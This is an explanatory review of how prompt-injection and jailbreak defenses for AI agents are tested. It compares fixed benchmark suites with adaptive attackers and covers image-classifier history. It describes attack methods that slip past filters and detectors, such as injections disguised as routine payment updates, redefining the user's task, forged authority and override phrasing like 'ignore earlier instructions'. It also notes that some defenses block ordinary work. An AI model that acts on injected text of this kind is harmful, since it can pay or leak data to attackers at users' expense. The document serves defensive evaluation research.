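A defense can also get a low ASR by preventing the agent from completing many of its tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter from ProtectAI that shuts the agent down whenever it flags a tool's output. The ASR fell to 8%, but utility under attack fell from 50% to 21%. The same type of filter reduced utility even more when Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran it on τ-bench, a set of long conversational tasks to which they had added data-stealing attacks. The ASR was 0%, but even without an attack, the agent completed only 7% of its tasks, compared with 52% without the filter.

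A company would notice if its assistant stopped working, but smaller losses of utility are easier to miss. Ma and colleagues found that two filters that scored well on static attacks, including ProtectAI's, cut clean utility by a quarter to a half. Some suites can't detect these losses. InjecAgent, an older benchmark that gives the agent a single prepared tool result, doesn't measure utility.

Utility scores also contain errors. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo cases in which the injection had overwritten information the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill. In one Slack task, the checking program required exactly one new message in a colleague's inbox, so an agent that sent the right message plus an extra one failed. Fixing such errors raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 61% to 72%.

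### When the grader is wrong

Jailbreak suites need a grader that can judge free text, and graders disagree. Chao and colleagues compared six graders with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and their replies. The worst, which looks for set phrases, agreed with the experts 56% of the time. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, agreed 91% of the time. Llama Guard, a model built for screening content, missed 61% of the replies that the experts considered jailbroken. A weak defense could therefore get a very low attack success rate on a suite that uses Llama Guard as its grader.

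The best two graders also wrongly flagged 10% and 12% of the harmless examples, some of which were deliberately borderline. A grader with that error rate can't distinguish an ASR of 1% from zero. People can recheck the few replies the grader flags, but its misses are harder to find among the hundreds of replies it passed.

Minor settings can also change the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum reply length could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching graders that earlier papers had used. Those papers didn't use a standard length, so their scores weren't comparable.

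AgentDojo's fixed checks avoid these problems, but they are strict. The travel goal that always failed with GPT-4o required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the agent often did only one of the two. The check recorded these cases as failed attacks, even though either action could harm the user.

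Errors can also make a system look worse than it is. Agent Security Bench, another suite, counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a tool that the attacker controls. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the suite's software was forcing those tools into the agent's selection. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate for undefended GPT-4o fell from 74% to 9%.

### Passing one benchmark and failing another

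If a low score reflected a general ability to stop prompt injection, a defense that did well on one benchmark should do well on others. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, tested this by running eight defenses on four agent benchmarks, all with fixed attacks. Besides InjecAgent and AgentDojo, they used AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks, and WASP, which hides injections in web pages. Their results for ASR were:

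| Defense | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 42% | 40% | 37% |
| PISanitizer | 3% | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| PromptArmor | 5% | 6% | 1% | 37% |
| DataFilter | 0% | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| Data Sentinel | 2% | 32% | 39% | 25% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 22% | 28% | 2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Attention Tracker | 1% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

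PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections from the text, looks strong on the first three benchmarks but makes no difference on WASP. PromptGuard, a filter, does well on WASP and badly on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On InjecAgent, all eight defenses score 5% or less, so a company that used only that suite could have been satisfied with any of them.

The columns aren't strictly comparable. Geng and colleagues used a smaller model for InjecAgent than for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and their version of WASP had 84 cases, each reduced to a single web page and graded by an LLM. Comparing each defense with the undefended agent in the same column is safer, and it still shows that PISanitizer and PromptArmor failed on WASP.

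The two defenses with low scores throughout also made the systems less useful. With SecAlign++, a model trained to ignore injections, the agent completed 19% of the user tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 52% without a defense. Attention Tracker, a detector, cut average clean utility from 74% to 15% in a separate test on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarizing documents. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, also found that most of the defenses it tested with GPT-4o got their low ASRs by blocking too much. Meta SecAlign was the most useful of them, but its ASR on AgentDyn was more than four times its 1.9% on AgentDojo.

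Geng and colleagues also compared two fixed attacks on those 13 sets of tasks. One combined several well-known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The other just stated what the attacker wanted. Against an undefended model, the combined attack succeeded 72% of the time and the plain request 56%. But the plain request did better against five of the eight defenses. It got past PISanitizer 11% of the time, compared with 4% for the combined attack, and past Data Sentinel 26% of the time, compared with 12%. The tricks that sway a model may also make an attack easier to detect. A team that chose its fixed attack by trying both on an undefended model would have picked the one that most of these defenses stopped more often.

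## What does an adaptive attacker do that a fixed suite does not?

When the company's security team runs its fixed suite, it sends the 200 emails, records the score and stops. Each blocked email counts in the filter's favor. An adaptive attacker learns something from each blocked email and uses it to write the next one.

### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the method for writing new ones.

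Suppose an attacker has a copy of the email assistant to practice on. They write ten versions of the email asking for the budget figures, and the filter blocks nine. The tenth, which presents the request as routine accounting procedure, gets past the filter, but the model does not act on it. A fixed suite would record ten failed attacks and stop there, but the attacker has learned that procedural language gets past the filter. Their next ten emails all use it and differ only in how they try to persuade the model.

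This works much better if the score shows partial progress. If the attacker could see only whether the assistant had sent the figures, all ten emails would look equally bad. Nasr and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no score essentially turns the loop into a random search.

### What the attacker can see

The feedback depends on the attacker's access to the system. An attacker with full access, which researchers call white-box access, has the model's parameters and can compute gradients to see how a small change to the input would change the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access.

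With access to output scores, the attacker can't look inside the model but can see the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Some companies provide these probabilities to developers. With access to output text only, the attacker sees just the replies. Access to a filter's output can vary too. If the attacker sees the filter's confidence score rather than only the word "blocked", they can tell when an email came close to getting through.

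A stranger emailing the assistant may not see its replies, but could buy the same product, or build something similar from the same model and filter, practice on that, and send the real target only the email that worked. An attack that works on one system doesn't always work on another. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) tested a jailbreak optimized on GPT-4 against two Claude models of the same generation. It worked on every request with Claude 3 Sonnet and on none with Claude 3 Opus.

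### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient-based attacks need full access to the model. A program uses gradients to guess which replacement tokens would make the attacker's desired output more likely, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, so it needs 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token string, which is typically gibberish. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable for text and used one against only one of the 12 defenses they tested.

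In a reinforcement learning attack, a second language model learns to attack the target. It writes a candidate attack, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring candidates more likely. This can work with only the target's output text if the attacker can score it, although Nasr and colleagues also used the target's output probabilities for several defenses. They ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case. An attacker also has to pay for the training. Against the Data Sentinel defense, their attacking model began with simple prompts that failed. It later found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defense.

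Search attacks also use a language model to write candidates, but without training it. The attacker's program gives the model some earlier attempts, with their scores and the target's responses, and prompts it for better ones. In Nasr and colleagues' version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidates and another model graded their progress from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied pool of good attempts so the search wouldn't settle on one idea too early. This kind of attack can work from output text alone, though against filters the researchers also fed back the filter's confidence score. They allowed up to 800 queries per case, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

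People can adapt attacks by hand. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed in an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. The organizers didn't tell them whether a defense was running. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success. Skilled people are expensive to hire, but they were the strongest attackers in the study.

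An adaptive attacker can still borrow from a fixed suite. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that recent adaptive attacks rewrite the injected text but still take their scenarios from static benchmarks. For example, Nasr and colleagues took 80 cases from AgentDojo and changed only the wording of the injected text, keeping the user's task and the attacker's goal.

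### Kerckhoffs's principle

Testers also have to decide how much the attacker knows about the defense. Security researchers usually follow a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883 for military ciphers: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. The owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a whole design takes far longer, and too many people know the design for it to stay secret.

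The secret word in Data Sentinel is like a key, since the company could generate a new one for every email. Data Sentinel's design is public, because the published paper describes it. A fair test would therefore hide the word from the attacker but reveal everything else. This extra knowledge can change the result. When Nasr and colleagues used full knowledge of MELON in their search attack, the attack's success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

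They also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense works, not how long it takes to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of commercial processors can break in 24 hours isn't secure as a good cipher is. A company could fairly reply that few ordinary criminals would rent a cluster to steal one budget, but that argument is weaker if one well-funded attacker can find an email that works and share it with everyone else.

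### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had already learned to test this way after a series of failures with image classifiers. An **adversarial example** is an input, such as a photo, altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. By 2017, researchers had proposed many defenses, including detectors for altered images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detection methods from seven papers. It considered an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows how it works but doesn't have its parameters, and one who knows everything. One method caught 98.5% of the images of handwritten digits that the unaware attacker had altered. Carlini and Wagner then aimed their attack at the detector as well as the classifier, and it succeeded every time while distorting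 the images only about 10% more. They found ways past all ten methods, although two made attacks harder on simple images.

A test suite written before a defense existed simulates an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. A score of 98.5% can be accurate for that attacker without showing how well the defense works against attackers who do.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose creators all claimed they resisted attackers with full access. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradients useless for guiding an attack. Adversarial examples still existed, but standard gradient-based attacks couldn't find them.

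Some defenses first passed the image through a cleaning step with no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran that step as normal but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. If a defense altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partially.

An adaptive test doesn't always break the defense. One of the remaining two defenses was adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks against the model throughout training and teach it to classify them correctly. The version that Athalye and colleagues tested still labeled 47% of images correctly under attack, and their results didn't contradict its developers' claims.

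*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses whose developers ran adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked 13 recent defenses, almost all of which had been through adaptive tests, and broke every one. Their attacks cut accuracy well below what the developers had reported, though not always to zero.

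Many developers had reused an attack that beat some earlier defense, without working out how to adapt it to their own defense. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and they used well-known tools. But no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### Canned inputs and canned procedures

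Part of the work could be automated, though. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave guidelines for testing defenses, but some developers who tried to follow them still got misleading results. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a program that runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that help. The attack counts as successful on an image if any of the four fools the classifier.

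AutoAttack is a canned procedure, but it creates new images for each classifier, guided by that classifier's outputs. AgentDojo's stock attack, by contrast, uses the same wording against every defense.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that had no random component. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, and in 13 cases it was more than ten percentage points lower. In the exception, it was 0.03 points higher. For the adversarially trained model that had held up in the 2018 study, accuracy fell only from 47% to 44%. Running four different attacks mattered because one classifier had 89% accuracy against one gradient attack and 0% against another.

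Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it in *RobustBench* to build a public ranking with more than 120 evaluations. They excluded classifiers that have no useful gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization on each image, because no standard procedure could judge these reliably. They also invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and listed the AutoAttack result alongside the lowest accuracy that anyone had found.

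The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image can alter which signals survive, so the gradients are useless to an attacker. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the random attack had done better than the gradient attacks, which is a sign of hidden gradients. They ran the random attack again from 30 starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now displays a warning when it detects this pattern.

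A fixed procedure can also miss parts of a defense that its designers didn't plan for. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors caught nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the standard setting. AutoAttack is designed only to fool the classifier, not to avoid a detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could change the procedure to account for it, as Carlini and Wagner had done.

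### Why language is harder

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why nothing as dependable as AutoAttack exists for language models. With images, researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes, such as 8/255 (about 3%) of each pixel's range. A change that small shouldn't turn a cat into a dog, so a program can tell whether an attack worked by checking whether the model's label changed. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so a program can follow the gradient in small steps.

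An attacker can send a language model any text, but words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. Jailbreaks also lack a precise definition of success, because no formula can determine whether an answer is harmful. Attack programs therefore often aim for a substitute, such as making the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. A program can check whether a prompt injection worked, but the yes-or-no result gives little indication of how close a failed attempt came.

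Programs found better attacks on image models than people did. But Rando and colleagues say people are still better at attacking language models, often through role-play, persuasion or long conversations that optimization programs struggle to discover.

Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a prompt template by hand, then had a program add a string of 25 tokens and change it at random, keeping changes that made the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. This method needs the model's output scores but not its gradients. They allowed up to 10,000 steps and often started from a string that had already worked on an easier request. They adapted the attack to each model, but not to each of the 50 harmful requests in their test.

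The standard template never worked against GPT-4o, and adding the random search barely helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o succeeded on 72% of requests, and adding the search raised that to 100%. A tester who had stopped after the standard template would have reported an attack success rate (ASR) of zero.

R2D2's developers had trained it to resist GCG, and the standard template worked on it 8% of the time, or 12% with the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts made up of a request followed by an odd string. When they switched to a template containing an example of the forbidden behavior, the success rate rose to 90%, or 100% with the search. For the Claude models, they used a feature that let developers write the beginning of the model's reply.

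Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on nearly every model they tried, all of them from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4 judged the answers, and on Claude 2.1 it wrongly counted a number of failed attacks as successes. Even a perfect score from the judge doesn't mean that an answer would be useful to a criminal. The more lasting finding is that no single method worked well on every model. The paper warns that even a large static suite such as HarmBench can greatly overestimate a model's resistance.

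An adaptive attack can lose much of its strength when testers reuse it without adapting it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares ready-made attacks on six models, including one listed only as "Adaptive", whose success rate ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the model. But a reused attack is sometimes enough to defeat a defense. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested its detector with the attack from Andriushchenko and colleagues, which makes no attempt to avoid detectors. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests with one model and 94% with another, and the detector flagged none of them.

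### Automating the attacker

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo as a rough counterpart to AutoAttack for prompt injection. It uses a fixed procedure to write new injections for each defense. Other researchers have asked whether AI can work out how to attack an unfamiliar defense, a task that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do.

In early tests, AI agents had modest success at breaking real defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published image defenses when given the code. One agent broke 75% of the defenses written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones.

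A year later, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that write new attack algorithms. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 existing methods and a program for scoring new ones, and let it run about 100 experiments. The agent produced an algorithm that got up to 80% of a separate set of harmful requests past an OpenAI filter model, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Other algorithms, which the agent had developed on unrelated models, succeeded 100% of the time against Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method.

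These attacks need full access to the target. The agent mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas, and it did much worse without the library of earlier methods. But in the filter experiment it adapted the procedure to one particular defense, which Tramèr and colleagues had said required a person. *Claudini* argues that developers should now treat such automated attacks as the minimum test for a new defense.

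System-level defenses haven't yet had the same scrutiny. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that their developers mostly report scores on fixed suites such as AgentDojo, and that no standard, independent adaptive test covers them. Some developers have attacked their own designs. CaMeL's developers, for example, showed that it could leak data through side channels, indirect signals that its rules don't control.

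## How far apart are static and adaptive results for prompt injection defenses?

At least six research teams have tested the same defenses or models with both static and adaptive attacks. The gap between the results ranges from 0 to 98 percentage points. It depends heavily on the attacker's budget, the model behind the defense, and what the researchers counted as a success.

### Twelve defenses, attacked one at a time

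Nasr and colleagues reported the largest gaps in a paper released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose 12 defenses that cover the main techniques and, for each, the attacks they thought most likely to work. They tested eight of the defenses on 80 AgentDojo cases, first with the benchmark's stock attack and then with their search attack. They tested the other four with a reinforcement learning attack, in which the attacking model could read the methods section of the paper that introduced the defense.

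Defenses that only change the prompt gave almost no protection. For Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, Nasr and colleagues report static attack success rates (ASRs) as low as 1% and adaptive ASRs above 95%. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, where the static ASR was only 5% even without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR only from 30% to 28%, so the static test alone was enough to show that it did very little on that model.

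Defenses that relied on training did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, failed in every case the researchers tried. Many of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's operator. Two of the 12 defenses were designed to stop jailbreaks. The ASR was 100% for Circuit Breakers, another training method, and 98% for RPO, a protective prompt optimized by a program. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures of training to its use of fixed or weak attacks, in contrast to the adversarial training that partly worked for image classifiers.

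With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, the search attack succeeded at least 90% of the time against the filters PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless mail. PIGuard already had this problem, since the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter and 74% without it.

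The two hidden-signal checks also failed. MELON, which compares two runs of the agent, stopped every stock attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the search attack succeeded 89% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. To beat it, an injection had to pass the secret-word check and make the model do a different job, such as sorting spam when the user had asked whether a review was positive. The attacking model learned to redefine the user's task instead of overriding it. The hijacked model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if it had no defense.

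Some defenses did make the attacker work harder. When the search attack succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Sending 46 strange emails from one address might attract attention, but an attacker could avoid this by practicing on a private copy of the system.

### Attacks with full access

Nasr and colleagues mostly worked without looking inside the models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access, including to the prompts. They tested eight defenses on 100 cases from InjecAgent, using agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. A gradient-based program added an optimized string to each injection. The attack succeeded more than half the time against every defense on both agents.

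The Llama agent looked safe against the original injections, following only 9% of them even with no defense. In the cases where the injected action would harm the user directly, the defenses lowered the agent's average attack success rate to 5%, but the adaptive attacks raised it to 87%.

One of the eight defenses, a filter that blocks improbable sequences of words, shows how much of this came from adaptation. It caught none of the original injections, which are ordinary English, but 65% of them once the program had added its usual gibberish strings. Zhan and colleagues then switched to a method that produces more natural text, and the filter caught 1%. On the Vicuna agent, the attack success rate rose from 24% with strings optimized without regard to the filter to 76% with strings optimized to get past it. Both attacks used gradients and a lot of computing power, so effort alone doesn't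 explain the difference.

The team used a very strong attacker against two weak models and didn't measure how the defenses affected ordinary work. They also attacked each defense separately, so a combination might have held up better.

### People against the search program

In 29 scenarios, Nasr and colleagues tested defenses against both their search attack and the people in their contest. Each scenario combined a user task, an attacker goal, a model and a defense. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

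The comparison somewhat favors the humans. Up to 500 people attempted each scenario, while the program got one run of at most 800 queries, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The same contest also gives much lower success rates when they are calculated per submission. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, but most submissions failed. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON therefore offers some protection against a casual attacker, but someone who keeps trying could still get through.

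Spotlighting had no such effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where 29% of submissions succeeded without it and 44% with it. These rates don't show that Spotlighting helps attackers, because they depend on who took part and how often they resubmitted. Nasr and colleagues warn that many submissions came from inexperienced people or possibly from scripts.

### A cheaper attacker

AutoDojo, the benchmark from Ma and colleagues, simulates an attacker with a smaller budget and less information than the search program had. A language model writes one new injection per round for six rounds. After each round, it gets only the number of times the injection worked, not which defense is running. AutoDojo tries each injection on every user request that leads the agent to read the planted text, so the injection has to work on different users.

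Ma and colleagues ran this attack against ten defenses and five models, on 389 AgentDojo cases. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard's ASR rose from 0% under the stock attack to 28.0%. ASR rose from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter, a language model that strips injected instructions out of text, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI's detector. The rise was much smaller on some other models. PIGuard's ASR reached 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

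In one case that PIGuard missed, the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The stock attack puts an obvious message to the AI inside the bill, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version presents the attacker's account as the biller's updated payment details. Nothing in it sounds like an order, so PIGuard lets it through, and the agent pays the attacker.

Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, more rounds raised the ASR only a little, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve. When Ma and colleagues also showed the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the model focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections too mild to change the agent's behavior.

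Some system-level defenses, which limit what the agent may do, held up well. CaMeL's ASR on GPT-4o-mini was zero under both attacks. Against Progent and ROPE, the adaptive attack succeeded slightly less often than the static one, and both stayed below 10%. DRIFT, which relies partly on a language model's judgment while it runs, had an ASR of 2.6% under the static attack and 6.4% under the adaptive one. However, the agent completed only 26% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 67% without it. Progent and ROPE lowered that rate by at most seven points, though Progent left the agent almost useless on AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks.

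These results warrant caution, partly because four of AutoDojo's six authors also developed ROPE. In addition, the attack was refined against versions of DRIFT and Progent that used a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who practiced on the real configuration might do better.

### Vague requests

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content. Some requests include every detail, such as a change of address that gives the new address. Others, such as a request to pay a particular bill, name the action but leave the details to a file. In the vaguest, the user asks the agent to do whatever tasks it finds, such as everything on a to-do list at some web address.

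With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attack succeeded 17% of the time when the user's request was fully specified, 31% when it lacked details, and 54% when it was vaguest. For Protect AI's detector, the figures were 4%, 19% and 46%. If the user has told the agent to follow a list, the attacker only needs to add an item to it, and the item doesn't have to look like a command. The stock attack never succeeded against PIGuard for any of the three kinds of request, so it didn't reveal this weakness.

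The 54% is only 13 of 24 cases, drawn from four user tasks. Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, which has 12 such tasks, and found the same pattern in two of its three environments. The pattern seems plausible enough to matter for the email assistant. An employee who asks it to summarize one message gives an attacker much less opportunity than one who asks it to deal with everything in the inbox.

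### Do static tests at least rank defenses correctly?

A static test could still be useful if the defenses that scored best on it also did best against adaptive attackers. This was partly true in Nasr and colleagues' results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, under both static and adaptive attacks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses against five static attacks and six adaptive ones. On the small model Qwen3-4B, PIGuard had the lowest average attack success rate under the static attacks, 3.3%, and the highest under the adaptive attacks, 33.8%. The adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time with no defense, so PIGuard appears not to have helped against them. Meta SecAlign held up better, with the attack success rate rising from 3.5%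 to 12.5%.

He and colleagues also compared the strongest static attack on each defense with the strongest adaptive one. Averaged over the defenses, the attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on only 40 because they take more resources to run. The researchers chose those 40 partly because the undefended model had already proved vulnerable on them, so some of the rise may be due to the choice of cases.

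### Models with no added defense

Canned attacks can also make a model's own resistance look stronger. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best performers on AgentDojo. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest canned attack succeeded 11% of the time. A red team from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on held-out office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The red team had adapted the attacks to the model but did not need to tailor them to each task.

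*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested newer models by having one model attack another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker kept the history of all earlier rounds, while the defender started each round afresh, as it would if a stranger kept opening new conversations. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 7.9% of contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these percentages were still rising.

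The first-round attacks aren't canned, because the attacking model writes new ones, but it has not yet had any feedback. This makes it possible to separate the effect of learning from that of novelty. A further test separated the effect of learning from that of persistence. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while one that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them succeeded in none.

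Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could emerge over several rounds, which makes a gap like this more likely. The averages also combine results that differ widely by model and scenario. In a repeat of one scenario about protecting a password, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three. In another, about a forged change to a reviewer's score, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus in none.

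The researchers in this study also added a paragraph to the prompt telling the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. This cut the ASR from 41% to 26% over six scenarios. Attacks based on forged authority went from 23 successes in 90 contests to none, but the password scenario didn't improve. The attacker had only 15 rounds, so these results don't contradict those of Nasr and colleagues, whose search could use 800 queries.

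### The paired results

The table gives a selection of the results. For Jain and colleagues, the static column holds the first-round result.

| Study | Defense | Model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Attacker's access and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | Agent's outputs; 800 queries per case |
| Nasr and colleagues | None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | Same |
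| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | Same |
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting | Meta SecAlign 70B | 1% | 99% | Same |
| Nasr and colleagues | Prompt Sandwiching | Meta SecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% | Same |
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign | Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | Same |
| Nasr and colleagues | PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | Same, plus filter's score |
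| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | Same, plus filter's score |
| Nasr and colleagues | MELON | Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 95% | Same, plus full knowledge of the defense |
| Zhan and colleagues | Average of defenses, direct-harm cases | Vicuna-7B | 39% | 90% | Full access; gradient search per case |
| Zhan and colleagues | Average of defenses, direct-harm cases | Llama3-8B | 5% | 87% | Same |
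| Ma and colleagues | None | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | Number of successes only; six rounds |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 28.0% | Same |
| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 4.6% | Same |
| Ma and colleagues | DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% | Same |
| Ma and colleagues | CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | Same |
| He and colleagues | Average of defenses, strongest attack on each | Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | Agent's behavior; six attack methods |
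| NIST | None | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% | Human red team; no stated limit |
| Jain and colleagues | None | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% | Replies and score; 15 rounds |
| Jain and colleagues | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1% | 16.8% | Same |

### Why the gap varies so much

PIGuard stopped every static attack on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time on Pro and 4.6% of the time on Flash.

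The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Nasr and colleagues treated a case as broken if the search found a working injection within 800 queries. Ma and colleagues took the best new injection from six rounds and measured how often it worked across different requests. The first figure is closer to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying against one victim, while the second is closer to the risk from one who plants a single text that many people's requests might encounter.

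Repeating an attack gives it more chances to succeed, because a model doesn't always respond the same way twice. The US institute tried five attacker goals with an unchanged attack, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. So some of the gap in Nasr and colleagues' results may come from the number of attempts rather than from revising the attacks.

The model also limits how large the gap can be. AutoDojo's attack succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so no filter added to that model could show much of a gap. That might mean Haiku is robust, or that six rounds weren't enough. Results for GPT-5 Mini are a reason not to assume Haiku is robust. With no defense, GPT-5 Mini resisted every stock attack that Nasr and colleagues tried, but the search attack succeeded against it 75% of the time.

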